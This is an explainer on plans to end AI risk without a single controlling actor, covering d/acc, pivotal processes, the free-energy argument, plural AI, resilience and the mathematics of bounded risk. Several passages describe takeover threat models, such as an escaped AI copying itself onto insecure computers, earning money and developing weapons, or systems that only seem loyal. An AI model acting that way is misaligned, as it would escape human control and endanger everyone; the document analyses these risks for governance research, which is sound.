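# Distributed exits from AI risk with no single securing actor

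## What is a distributed exit from AI risk?

A distributed exit from AI risk is a way out of the danger from advanced AI that many actors bring about together and none could enforce alone. The actors may be companies, governments, universities, volunteer programmers or ordinary users. They make the world harder to attack, spread AI widely and keep one another's power in check. The hope is that eventually no single person, firm or machine will be able to do irreversible damage.

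Most plans for surviving advanced AI depend on a securing actor, meaning the lab, state, coalition, institution or AI system that ends the danger and keeps it from returning. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists four forms of the danger: loss of control over AI systems that far surpass people, misuse by malicious or careless groups, war between great powers, and the lock-in of a harmful regime. A plan has to deal with all four, but a strong securing actor can reduce one while increasing another. For example, a government able to stop every rogue laboratory on Earth may also be impossible to remove.

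### The danger and the end of it

The acute risk period is the time during which some actor could build or release AI that causes an irreversible catastrophe and nothing reliably prevents it. Suppose ten companies can each train an AI system capable of escaping its makers' control and seizing power. If nine take every precaution and the tenth cuts corners, the period lasts as long as the tenth is free to go ahead. LessWrong's wiki entry *Acute Risk Period* defines the term more broadly, as any time when it is possible to destroy all of civilisation, for instance by nuclear war.

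The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2017) reasoned backwards from a good future to argue that the acute risk period has to end first. Nobody can yet say with confidence what the best long-run future looks like, so humanity needs a stable period to work it out, and it cannot have one while somebody may destroy everything next year.

An exit from AI risk should lead to existential security, a state in which the risk of existential catastrophe is negligible and stays so. The philosopher Toby Ord developed the idea in *The Precipice* (2020), and *What is existential security* collects the main passages. Ord wants to reach a place where the risk "is low and stays low". If every AI laboratory paused for two years, the risk during those years might be small, but the world would not be secure, because work would then resume with the danger unchanged. Ord also wants the risk to keep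 falling, since even a small constant risk adds up over a long enough future, but he does not require it to reach zero.

One way to get security would be to put a single actor in charge of everything. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A world dictatorship would be a singleton, and so would a democratic world republic or a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. Bostrom sees coordination as the attraction, since a singleton could stop an arms race that independent states cannot. The risk is that everything depends on one agency. If one state among many goes bad, its people can leave, and other states can overtake it or intervene, but none of this is possible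 under a bad singleton.

Bostrom's definition of a singleton covers more than world government. It also includes a moral code that spreads everywhere because its followers favour one another and can check who complies, provided the code coordinates behaviour across world society. By that definition, a distributed exit that worked extremely well might also be a singleton. The dispute in AI governance is mostly about the narrower case of a single power that no rival can challenge, and distributed plans try to reach security without such a power.

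### What counts as a theory of victory

In warfare, a theory of victory describes what winning would mean and, in outline, how to get there. Katzke and Bullock of the research group Convergence Analysis applied the idea to AI in their 2024 essay *AI governance needs a theory of victory*. They objected that people in the field tend to work from a list of disasters to avoid. They think AI governance would gain from working toward one sound overall arrangement instead of handling each threat separately, partly because a measure against one threat can undermine the work against another.

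On this account, a theory of victory consists of an endgame and a strategy for reaching it. The endgame must be secure, which Convergence Analysis roughly defines as having an expected time to failure of several hundred or several thousand years. Ord sets a higher bar, treating even an expected ten thousand years as only a start. The endgame must also keep humanity's options open, which rules out a tyranny, even one that prevented every AI disaster, and a mediocre future that nobody could revise.

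A strategy has to be plausible, which rules out persuading every major lab to stop immediately and voluntarily. It also has to prescribe action, which rules out hoping that an unforeseen technical barrier will halt the field. The theory as a whole should be robust, meaning that it holds up whether powerful AI comes soon or late, whether its abilities grow gradually or suddenly, and whether making it safe is easy or hard. No single plan is likely to do that. Convergence Analysis expects a robust theory to be a set of conditionals, with a different endgame and strategy for each kind of world.

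Convergence Analysis considers the standard so demanding that nuclear deterrence fails it, even though no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The threat of mutual destruction deters governments only if they behave enough like rational agents, and nobody can guarantee that they always will. This matters for distributed exits because nuclear deterrence is the best-known security arrangement with no one in charge.

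### Three candidates, one of them without an enforcer

Convergence Analysis applies these criteria to three candidates. One, a moratorium, would indefinitely prevent AI development beyond some threshold. It would provide security for as long as it held, and it would preserve options, since humanity could lift it once robust safeguards existed. But it would be hard to maintain, because states and companies want advanced AI both for the advantage over rivals and for its ordinary benefits. A moratorium therefore needs strong international institutions with real control over access to computing power, which makes those institutions the securing actor.

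An AI leviathan is a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with one, that has the power to enforce security. That system or agency is the securing actor. The first developer of such a system might set it up alone, or several developers might agree to create it together. Enforcement is much easier than under a moratorium run by people, but the makers have to get the leviathan right the first time, because they may have no way to correct a mistake once it is in power.

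Defensive acceleration would direct advanced AI towards protective technology, for example in computer security, biosecurity and AI safety research, until defence outpaces attack and continues to do so. The term comes from Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the Ethereum blockchain, whose programme is called d/acc. This is the candidate that lacks a securing actor, because nobody has the job of stopping the last reckless developer. The world therefore has to be able to withstand whatever that developer does.

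The difference is one of degree. Convergence Analysis wants governments to fund defensive research, reward companies that pursue it and prohibit some offensive technologies outright, and someone would have to enforce those prohibitions. Where slowing offensive AI requires agreement among states, they would be tempted to cheat, as they would under a moratorium. The essay concludes that defensive acceleration is plausible but challenging, and may work better as a complement to another theory of victory than on its own. Its doubts are about how to reach the end state, which it accepts would be secure. That is true almost by definition of a world where defence stays ahead of attack indefinitely.

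### Who secures the exit

Plans for ending AI risk can be sorted by the actor who is supposed to do it.

- A lab: MIRI thought in 2017 that the likeliest good outcome ran through one well-run AI project with a technological lead, which would use a deliberately limited system to end the acute risk period.
- A state: in the scenario that Barnett and Scher call the US National Project, the American government races to build advanced AI and then takes unilateral control of its development worldwide.
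- A coalition: Martin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, describe a version in which allied nations take over their AI labs, formally or in effect, and use them to establish a dominant position.
- An international body: Barnett and Scher favour an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional machinery that would let the world halt dangerous AI work together.
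- An AI system: a leviathan enforces the rules itself.
- Nobody in particular: many actors each do a part, none can enforce the result alone, and this last kind of plan is the distributed exit.

The last group includes defensive acceleration and AI researcher Andrew Critch's pivotal processes, in which many institutions achieve through separate actions the result that others would seek through one decisive act.

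Inclusion in this list does not always mean that someone has offered to take on the role. *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* explained that the 2017 scenario described what would least surprise MIRI if things went well, and that MIRI was not trying to build such a system, as some readers had thought. People can also change their choice of securing actor while keeping their diagnosis. In 2023 MIRI turned to seeking an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, still with the aim of ending the acute risk period.

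Other classifications use different criteria. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, sorts scenarios by what saves humanity: scientific barriers keep AI weak, humanity bans the research, powerful systems have goals that leave people alive, or people reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. A ban could be enforced through treaties and inspectors, but Cappelen and colleagues also describe one that rests on a taboo, like the taboo against human cloning, and a taboo has no securing actor. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) ranks plans by political will, from strong international cooperation down to a small team inside a company with hardly any institutional support. Even that small team is a securing actor, though a weak one.

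Much of the appeal of a single securing actor comes from a belief about how AI will develop, which *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues) calls the dominance doctrine. Under this doctrine, AI systems take over AI research, so a small lead grows until no competitor can catch up. The leader then acquires weapons and defences good enough to neutralise its rivals easily, and can forcibly stop every other AI programme. If the doctrine is right, the leader will be the one to secure the exit, perhaps with very bad results, unless somebody prevents such a lead from opening up. Distributed plans are more feasible under what the paper calls the replacement doctrine, in which AI takes over a great deal of human work without letting any one actor prevail over all the others.

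### What distributed plans rely on

Distributed plans rely on defensive technology, wide access to AI and a balance of power. Defensive technology reduces the damage any attacker can do. Wide access means many people can use capable AI, so that no small group holds all the capability. This access often comes through open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A balance of power means no state, company or AI system is strong enough to impose itself on the rest.

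The three can support one another. CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, a set of scenarios from a European think tank, presents open-weight models as a safeguard against concentrated power, but one that requires robust defences against misuse. Each can also exist without the others. A government with a large technological lead could keep its best models secret and share only the defences they produce, which would protect the world without wide access or balance. Companies could release highly capable models to everyone without matching defences, and Barnett and Scher think this is roughly where the default path leads.

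A balance of power can also exist on its own. Barnett and Scher describe a "Threat of Sabotage" scenario in which states hold back one another's AI projects by threatening to wreck them. The projects would need enough security to keep their models away from terrorists, but not so much that rival governments couldn't look inside and interfere. Access stays narrow, and fear of sabotage provides the restraint without any need for better defences against AI attacks. *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, compares nine strategies, some of which also try to preserve an international balance and place less value on a bigger American lead over China. So an argument against open-weight models, for example, doesn't refute the case for better defences, and someone can want rival powers to check one another without wanting everyone to have the most capable AI.

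It is unclear whether these ingredients would produce an end state. Barnett and Scher do not believe that light regulation or mutual threats of sabotage clearly lead to a "victory state", meaning low ongoing existential risk from advanced AI. One commenter on the Convergence Analysis essay proposed a world of several powers that avoid conflict through good relations or deterrence. Another replied that nobody could assume such a truce would hold as machine intelligence rose, and expected something else to replace it within a few years. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI-driven technological revolution could leave states unsure of the balance of power and afraid of being overtaken, and notes that analysts since Thucydides have treated uneven growth as a cause of war.

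An actor who breaks a shared restraint may gain an advantage over those who keep it, and in a distributed plan no one has the standing power to stop that actor. A new discovery could also make attack much easier than any defence available at the time. Barnett and Scher expect biological weapons to be much easier to use than to defend against, and call it reckless to rely on defence keeping up. They accept that strict controls on the supply chains for dangerous technology would improve the odds. But such controls would probably require much more government, which starts to reintroduce a securing actor.

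The remaining doubt is whether a distributed exit can happen quickly enough. Protective technology has to be invented, paid for and installed in many places, while a single reckless project might need to succeed only once. Unlike a plan with a securing actor, a distributed exit has no moment when someone steps in, so its supporters have to explain what protects the world while the defences are still being built.

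## What do the main distributed plans propose?

Supporters of a distributed exit disagree about the main danger. Some expect a superintelligent AI to try to seize power, and want the world to be ready for it. Others worry more about a government or company using AI to seize power, and distrust anyone who asks for special authority in the name of safety. Both camps have produced proposals, which differ on who should act, what to build and what would make an attack fail.

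### d/acc

Buterin's programme grew out of an older principle, differential technology development. People often cannot stop a useful technology from being developed, but they can influence which technologies come first. Bostrom proposed this in a 2002 paper on existential risks, with molecular nanotechnology as one of his examples. He wanted defensive systems in place before many independent powers could acquire nanotechnology weapons. *Differential Technology Development* (Sandbrink et al., 2022) identifies three kinds of technology worth accelerating. Safety technologies make a risky technology less dangerous, defensive technologies limit the harm when someone misuses it, and substitutes offer similar benefits with less risk.

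A government could follow this principle centrally, by classifying dangerous research and ordering vaccines. Buterin wanted a version that would not depend on a central authority. *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) responded to a manifesto in which the investor Marc Andreessen called for renewed enthusiasm about technology and markets. Buterin shared much of the enthusiasm, but he thought the direction of progress mattered as well as its size, and that companies maximising profit would not find the right direction by themselves. He argued that people should build technologies that shift the balance between attack and defence towards defence, without giving more power to central authorities, and he stated this more fully in a sequel, *d/acc* (2025).

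He connects the two halves by claiming that small communities can govern themselves where defence is easy, because a stronger neighbour cannot easily conquer them. Where attack is easy, he expects a war of all against all and then rule by the strongest. In *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI* (2024), an interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, he gives Switzerland as his main example, because its mountains helped protect it when Nazi forces surrounded it. He contrasts it with the Mongolian steppe, where people had to conquer or be conquered. He argues that technology can make the rest of the world more like the mountains. A few chosen cases cannot establish a rule. The summary of the interview also mentions the Mohists of ancient China, who helped cities build better walls, which reduced the toll of invasion until attackers developed better siege weapons.

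Buterin divides defensive technology into four kinds:

- **Physical defence** covers large-scale dangers such as war. Buterin is wary of weapons, even defensive ones, because a tool built for one conflict may turn up in another. He is keener on helping people survive disruption. Most deaths in a serious nuclear war would come from broken supply chains, he says, so he would like every village to have its own solar power and a greater capacity to grow food.
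- **Biological defence** covers disease. Its tools include air filters, monitoring of wastewater for unusual pathogens, and vaccines that any modern medical facility could make from open instructions.
- **Cyber defence** protects computers and data. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program does what it should, and sandboxing confines a program so that it cannot damage the rest of the machine.
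- **Information defence** deals with material that people may not agree is hostile, such as possible misinformation. Buterin likes prediction markets and Community Notes, a system that lets users of the social network X add context to misleading posts, because neither needs an elite to decide what is true for everyone else.

Three of these would each counter a way an AI might take over. Cyber defence would counter attempts to hack the world's computers, biological defence would limit the harm from an engineered plague, and information defence would make it harder for the AI to win people's trust or turn them against one another.

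Buterin's most detailed account of how an attack would fail concerns disease. In the 2024 interview he imagines someone releasing a virus that kills 45% of the people it infects, spreads from each case to 18 others and has a long incubation period. Today it would be halfway across the world before anyone began to respond. In a prepared world, wastewater samples and public posts about feeling ill would reveal it much sooner. Many governments and hobbyists would run the same open tools, so no single government could hide the outbreak.

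The 2025 essay continues the story with an outbreak in 2042. A day after scientists sequence the virus, pocket air testers can download an update that detects it. Instructions for a vaccine should follow within weeks. Meanwhile, about 60% of people put on a mask when a tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive. Because filters have cleaned most indoor air, these measures are enough to keep each case from causing more than one new infection on average, and the disease disappears in two months without a compulsory lockdown. The same virus might have been five times worse than Covid twenty years earlier. Still, this outbreak is a much easier test than the 45% virus, and nothing suggests that anyone designed the 2042 strain to get past the filters and testers, which an intelligent attacker would know about.

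Open-source programmers, scientists and start-ups would do much of the building, with cryptocurrency communities as early users. Funding is a problem because something anyone can copy, such as a vaccine recipe, is hard to sell. Buterin has spent years on ways to fund such public goods. In his latest, deep funding, jurors answer narrow questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a particular outcome. Anyone can then submit an AI model that predicts answers to the many questions the jurors had no time for. The scheme assigns credit to each project using the combination of models that best matches the jurors' answers. Governments can also pay. Buterin said in 2024 that many neglected measures against disease would require no authoritarianism and perhaps $5 billion of public money at most.

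He defends the combination by considering what happens without one part of it. People who want decentralised acceleration without a special effort on defence may avoid a dictatorship for a while. But in a world that favours attack, they face a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone posing as a protector and holding power permanently. They also have no good answer if humans as a whole lose power to AI.

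Buterin argues that people who accept central control for the sake of defence forget that the centre can be the source of the danger. His example is Covid, where research funded by several governments may have caused the pandemic, and the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. He also objects to combining decentralised defence with slower technological progress, because this gives up large benefits and rewards whoever cheats most discreetly. He grants that restraint can work for a time, as nuclear non-proliferation has so far, but thinks it cannot work forever.

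The argument about cheating also applies to d/acc. Someone who would secretly break a pause could also secretly build a weapon, and a programme that merely favours defence does not stop them. Buterin replies that the plan can still work if attackers have the advantage in one domain, since strong defences elsewhere may compensate. Cannons made castles obsolete, but he doubts that warfare as a whole clearly favours attackers more than it did a thousand years ago. A reader of the interview reasonably found this hard to follow. Secure computers do not help someone who has caught an engineered disease, and nuclear weapons make it odd to call the balance in physical warfare unclear.

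AI safety researchers instead objected that the defences would take decades, while superintelligence might take only a few years. Buterin called this the most compelling argument against his 2023 essay, and in 2025 he added liability rules and an emergency pause on AI hardware as temporary measures. In the long run, he hopes AI will work as a tool and become more closely linked to human minds, until superintelligence is a combination of people and machines.

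In late 2026, Buterin argued in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) against a rival strategy that the blogger Scott Alexander calls Plan C. Under Plan C, the companies that care most about safety race ahead, pause together just before reaching dangerous superintelligence, and use their lead to make one system safe. They release it at the last moment before less careful rivals catch up. Buterin says that this amounts in practice to a nationalist race for dominance, even if the motives are much better. He wants people to adopt strategies that would still make the world better if everyone adopted them, but every lab can tell itself that it is the good one. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that he called instead for wider defensive capacity, split model weights and broader access to open-weight AI.

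### Pivotal processes

Plan C resembles a pivotal act, one large action by one actor that ends the acute risk period, but is more cautious. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that something so drastic was needed because if one lab builds a safe AI and does nothing forceful with it, another lab may destroy the world six months later. He argued that weaker measures would not stop the next developer. His example of an adequate response was an AI that burns all the GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI systems.

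Days later, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch (2022) agreed that humanity needed a large change of course and that anything powerful enough to bring it about alone would be unsafe. He concluded that nobody should try to make that change alone, and that a pivotal process spread over many institutions might reach the same outcome.

Critch's example is an "AI immune system" with two parts. The whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes much more secure, and a network of non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse emitters, which can disable electronics, stands ready to shut down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI agents. If one institution imposed this on the world, it would be a pivotal act. But one company could design the emitters, another could manufacture them, and several states could each install them on their own territory. Critch uses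 the example to show that either one institution or many could bring about the same result. He does not insist that this system would be enough to make the world safe.

He thinks the distributed history is safer for reasons that apply well before anyone switches anything on. A lab that plans to destroy the world's AI chips frightens other labs, which may rush to carry out their own pivotal acts before it succeeds. It also has to recruit people willing to violate property rights and national borders. A chief executive would have reason to fear such employees, since one of them might decide that the greater good required stealing the AI. A process spread over many institutions would cause less alarm. It would also change the world gradually, which leaves some chance to notice a mistake.

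Critch admits that the coordination problems are very hard and does not predict that humanity will solve them. Yudkowsky asked him who would run the emitters, and suspected that the answer was a world dictatorship. One commenter wrote that engineers can already build systems that are effectively impossible to hack, by fixing the code permanently and leaving out general-purpose parts. Another doubted that a detector of rogue AI could be built this way, because it would have to process a great deal of information with complicated, regularly updated software, which a superhuman hacker could probably break into. The first commenter could not tell what the detector would look for, or how it would distinguish a rogue AI from human hackers. A false alarm would wreck legitimate equipment. And if the suspect computer were in China and the nearest emitter in the United States, somebody would have to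 decide whether to attack Chinese territory.

Critch's argument therefore gives labs good reasons not to plan a takeover, even a well-meant one, but it is weaker on the end state it proposes. A network that can disable computers on suspicion is dangerous whoever built it. Dividing it among many owners would limit abuse, but any one of them could leave a gap.

### Using up the free energy

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who now heads the Alignment Research Center, rejected the pivotal act on different grounds. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) argued that safe AI can make the world less vulnerable step by step, so no single action has to be decisive.

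He suggests three ways this could happen. Aligned AI systems, meaning those that do what their developers and users intend, can speed up research on aligning their successors. They can help show that unaligned systems are dangerous, which may persuade people to act. They can also consume the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively.

In physics, free energy is energy available to do useful work. Christiano uses the term as a metaphor for the opportunities that a newly escaped AI could exploit. In a world much like that of 2022, such an AI could copy itself onto millions of badly protected computers and earn money from the plentiful paid work that it can do better and more cheaply than people. If it invented a new weapon, armies and police forces would have nothing comparable.

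If the same AI escaped after equally capable, aligned systems had been at work for several years, it would find it much harder to gain resources and power. Those systems would have fixed most of the security flaws in computers. They would already be doing the jobs it could have done for money and trading in the markets where it could have made a profit. Armies and police would have better technology, so a surprise weapon would give it less of an advantage.

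Much of this could happen without anyone agreeing to a plan. A bank would pay for better security to prevent theft, and a company would replace costly labour to save money. Developers, businesses, governments and ordinary users would all take part, most of them without thinking of themselves as defending the world against rogue AI. Christiano also imagines more deliberate help, such as AI systems that help negotiate and enforce agreements on destructive technologies. If this succeeded, the danger would fall gradually, with no clear point at which it ended.

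The argument depends on how AI develops. Christiano expects systems to improve fairly continuously, so that before any AI can overpower humanity with exotic technology, somewhat weaker ones will already have transformed research and industry. He also expects AI to improve itself by doing research and development much as people do. If so, by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it should also be able to greatly speed up alignment research. If instead one system leaped far ahead of all others, the aligned systems in use at the time would be too weak to have used up the opportunities that mattered.

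This plan depends even more on alignment. If the AI systems throughout the economy only seemed loyal, its opportunities would already have gone to misaligned AI. Christiano wrote in the same post that powerful AI had a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, and that no alignment plan at the time was particularly likely to work without a lot of revision. People might also refuse to let even a trusted AI use some of the free energy, for instance if doing so meant handing over control of nuclear weapons.

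Christiano also objected to pivotal acts on political grounds. He argued that a lab with enough hard power to restrict the world's computers would also have enough to dictate a new world order, and existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their survival. He thought persuading governments to adopt a similar restriction would be an unusual success by historical standards, but more likely to work than Yudkowsky's pessimism implied.

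His recent statements are more urgent. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gives a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year. He wants the labs to pause algorithmic progress until they can secure their models and research secrets, because China might otherwise steal the technology during rapid progress and leave them unable to slow down. He also thinks no single current approach to alignment is more likely than not to give people control over superintelligence. A pause is compatible with the free-energy argument, because existing aligned systems could keep repairing computers and doing useful work during it. But if only a year remains, ordinary commerce has very little time to use up the opportunities.

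### Plural AI

Christiano's mechanism would in principle work if a few companies supplied all the aligned systems. Ramez Naam, a technologist and science fiction writer, regards that as a danger in itself. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam (2026) calls concentration of power the greatest risk from AI. He was born in Egypt under a dictatorship, and his father learned how much the government had lied only after reading uncensored books in America.

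Naam's alternative is to make AI capabilities available as broadly as possible. His plan relies on competing AI companies, developers of open-weight models, and the billions of people and organisations that would use their models. He thinks several companies with closed models are already much better than one because they make a monopoly less likely, and that open-weight models "add on top of that" a further check, but he does not demand that every model be open. He also thinks a monopoly is less natural in AI than in operating systems. People stay with an operating system partly because their software and colleagues depend on it, whereas switching between language models can be very easy.

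An attacker would then face defenders with good tools. The owner of a small website could use a capable model to look for weaknesses in the site, without waiting for a large company to decide it was worth protecting. Naam would also like the whole community to use "each other's AIs, to check each other's AIs". A competitor's model might be more likely to find a hidden flaw or bias in a company's model than another copy of the same model would be.

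*two ai futures to choose from* contrasts a plural world, which Naam favors, with a singleton built by "the most trustworthy people, who also happened to get there first". Safety in the singleton world comes from impeccable design, while in the plural world it comes from widespread capability and from checks and balances among those who have it. Naam expects the plural world to be messy, like democracy. He expects accidents and malicious uses, as there were with the printing press and the internet, but thinks the benefits will again outweigh them.

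Naam puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks AI is too powerful for this. He argues that more than a century of history supports the fear of concentrated power, while the fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments. He describes the historical evidence fairly but makes the choice sound simpler than it is. An international moratorium or a handful of licensed developers would be neither a singleton AI nor a plural world. History also offers little evidence about a danger that would be irreversible the first time it occurred. One reader of the essay objected that diversity is not good in itself, and asked Naam to picture a world with a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

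Naam says he would reconsider if he really believed that "an AI model by itself could pose a material extinction risk", but he attaches no test result or probability to this condition. Because of the words "by itself", a model with no goals of its own that could guide a small group through making a lethal virus might never meet it. Naam responds separately to misuse of that kind, arguing that every technology has caused damage and that the proposed solutions carry their own risk of totalitarianism.

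### Resilience

Another proposal starts from the ordinary institutions that will have to cope with AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. They object to treating it as a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent, though they do not deny that it may transform society.

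On that view, the natural policy is resilience, a society's capacity to limit harm and recover from it. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer it to non-proliferation, which would try to restrict powerful models to a few actors. They doubt that governments could enforce such a restriction for long, and they think it would create single points of failure. They want the main protection against misuse to lie outside the model, close to where the harm would occur. For example, criminals send deceptive "phishing" emails to steal passwords or money. An AI asked for a persuasive email often cannot tell whether a marketer or a thief will send it, but an email filter can block a phishing message when it arrives, whichever model wrote it.

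Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this position with both utopian and dystopian visions of AI. They point out that a model can score highly on a benchmark and still be of limited use in real work. They think the pace of AI's effects will depend mostly on how fast people and organisations can change.

Governments and public institutions therefore have the most to do. An attacker would have to get past many separate safeguards, and breaching one would not bring down the rest. Success would mean that society keeps functioning and corrects its mistakes as AI spreads, with no single moment of victory.

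This plan is probably the easiest to begin, since better-defended hospitals and power grids would be worth having even if no AI ever went rogue. It is also the least like an exit from the acute risk period. A society can recover from fraud, or from a cyberattack that closes hospitals for a week, but its preparations would have to keep even the worst attack from causing an irreversible catastrophe. The slow pace at which organisations adopt AI doesn't protect against everyone either, because a criminal gang can start using a new model on the day it comes out, even if a hospital may need years to change its procedures.

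### Where the plans conflict

| Plan | Who acts | What they build | What stops an attacker | What success looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d/acc | Programmers, scientists, start-ups and funders | Physical, biological, cyber and information defences open to all | Attacks become harder and do less damage | People keep their freedom and agency as technology advances |
| Pivotal process | Several states, companies and other institutions | Shared protection, such as a secure internet with emitters | Machines running rogue AI shut down | Humanity reaches a safer path that no single institution imposed |
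| Using up free energy | Developers and users of aligned AI | Better alignment, security and technology | A rogue AI finds few opportunities to grow | The danger shrinks step by step |
| Plural AI | Competing labs, open-weight developers and the public | Many widely available models | Defenders have strong AI too, and models check one another | Nobody has a monopoly on powerful AI |
| Resilience | Governments, public institutions and organisations using AI | Stronger institutions and safeguards near the point of harm | Many separate safeguards limit the damage | Society absorbs AI's harms and recovers |

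A person could support several of these plans at once. Nearly all of them include secure software in some form, and air filters would fit into either d/acc or a resilience programme. The plans start to conflict over the most capable models.

Naam and Buterin both favour open weights, though Buterin complains that many enthusiasts for decentralised AI pay too little attention to defence. Narayanan and Kapoor's case against non-proliferation also supports open weights. Christiano's call for labs to secure their models and secrets conflicts with open weights, at least at the frontier, because a lab cannot protect weights it has already released. Critch's immune system would be harder to run if powerful open-weight models were common, because its operators would have to monitor a huge number of privately owned machines and distinguish rogue agents from hobbyists' experiments.

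Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, describes a July letter supporting open weights that Microsoft organised and 235 companies signed, including Nvidia, Amazon and later OpenAI. Some of the signatories sell the chips and computing services that open models run on. Support on this scale makes it politically harder to restrict open weights, whatever the merits of the safety argument.

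The plans also disagree about speed. Buterin wants to accelerate defensive technology and would accept a temporary AI slowdown in an emergency. Christiano wants to slow algorithmic progress now. Naam considers the controls a slowdown might require dangerous in themselves, and Narayanan and Kapoor would put the effort into making society more resilient. Critch's argument is compatible with either speed, but a process that needs the cooperation of many states would benefit from extra time.

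The plans also conflict over the use of force. Buterin objects to giving central authorities more power, while Critch's example involves equipment that can destroy other people's computers. Spreading ownership of that equipment across many countries might reassure someone who shares Buterin's worries, but the owners would still need common rules for when to use it.

Much of the disagreement depends on how likely it is that an AI could take over by itself. Christiano puts the chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year at one in three, which is close to the condition under which Naam says he would stop preferring plural AI. Naam would have grounds to favour tighter control of the most powerful models if he shared that estimate, while Naam's doubts about runaway AI would give Christiano much less reason to ask the labs to stop if he accepted them.

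## Must a plan end AI risk, or is it enough to bound it?

None of the distributed plans ever ends the danger. A critic can object that they are therefore not exits, because a small risk that never goes away will eventually cause a catastrophe.

### Why a steady risk is fatal

If the chance of catastrophe is p every year, the chance of getting through one year is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n years is (1 − p)^n. The cumulative risk, meaning the chance of at least one catastrophe during those n years, is therefore

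1 − (1 − p)^n.

If the risk stays at 1% a year, the chance of surviving a century is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the cumulative risk is about 63%. After 500 years it is above 99%. A lower annual risk only delays this. At 0.1% a year, the cumulative risk takes a thousand years to reach 63%, but it keeps rising towards 100%.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) applies this to a world that stops developing new technology. The risk from its existing dangers would stay above zero permanently, so catastrophe would become inevitable. Returning to the technology of 1924 wouldn't help, because humanity would have to live through the last century's nuclear standoffs again, and if it did so enough times, one of them would presumably end in catastrophe.

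The formula assumes that humanity faces the same risk anew each year, which may not be true of AI. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of the philosopher David Thorstad, argues that superintelligence is not a risk that humanity runs again and again. Either it is impossible, or people survive its arrival, or they don't. If the first superintelligence has a 20% chance of killing everyone and AI is harmless after that, the total risk from AI is 20% over any length of time. This is a good objection to applying the formula mechanically, but it helps a plan with one developer more than a plan with many. If a dozen companies build superintelligent systems to different designs, each new design may carry its own risk of killing everyone.

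### Risk that falls fast enough

The total risk approaches certainty because the yearly risk stays the same. If the yearly risk instead starts at 1% and declines smoothly, halving every decade, each year's risk is about 0.933 times the previous year's. The sum over an endless future is then 0.01 / (1 − 0.933), or about 0.149, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is slightly lower, at about 14%. This is a bounded risk. It never reaches zero, but its total over all future time stays below a stated limit.

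*What is existential security* quotes an example from Ord in which risk falls more slowly. If the risk is 1% this century and falls by a tenth each century after that, humanity has a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. Ord proposes a strict risk budget for humanity's whole future, which each generation should use with great care.

The same arithmetic gives very different totals for different starting points and rates of decline:

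| Yearly risk | Total over the first century | Total over all time |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, never falling | 63% | Certain |
| 0.1%, never falling | 10% | Certain |
| 1%, halving every century | 52% | 77% |
| 1%, halving every decade | 14% | 14% |
| 10%, halving every decade | 78% | 78% |
| 1% in the first year, a half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third, and so on | 5% | Certain, but only about 25% after a trillion years |

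The total risk can be finite and still be terribly high. If the risk is 10% in the first year and halves every decade, humanity probably doesn't survive. The early years matter most in any steep decline. In the 14% example, half of the sum comes from the first ten years.

The last row, by contrast, fails a strict mathematical test because its total risk approaches certainty over unlimited time. But over any period anyone can plan for, it would leave humanity much safer than several of the rows above it. The total risk over a realistic future matters more than whether an infinite sum converges.

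For the same reason, a low constant rate of risk might be enough. *What is existential security* supposes that humanity has a trillion years before it reaches some physical limit, such as the death of the last stars, and reduces existential risk to one in 100 trillion a year. The total risk over that time would be around 1%, even if the annual rate never fell any further. The arithmetic is right, though nobody could ever check that a risk was that small.

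Humanity has always faced natural extinction risks, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that puts the total natural risk below one in 870,000 a year, or roughly 0.01% a century. An AI risk of that size would hardly change humanity's prospects, so this is a sensible definition of "negligible".

### What makes the yearly risk fall or rise

A defence makes the risk fall over time only if its effects accumulate. Testing wastewater for new pathogens has to be repeated every year, and spending the same amount each year gives roughly the same protection. But a proof that a widely used program lacks some kind of flaw protects everyone who runs it afterwards, so next year's effort can go into another program. Ord similarly argues that understanding existential risks and building institutions to manage them reduces risk in many later periods, so the danger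 could keep falling with constant effort. He adds that the supply of new man-made dangers may be limited, for instance because technology eventually reaches a ceiling.

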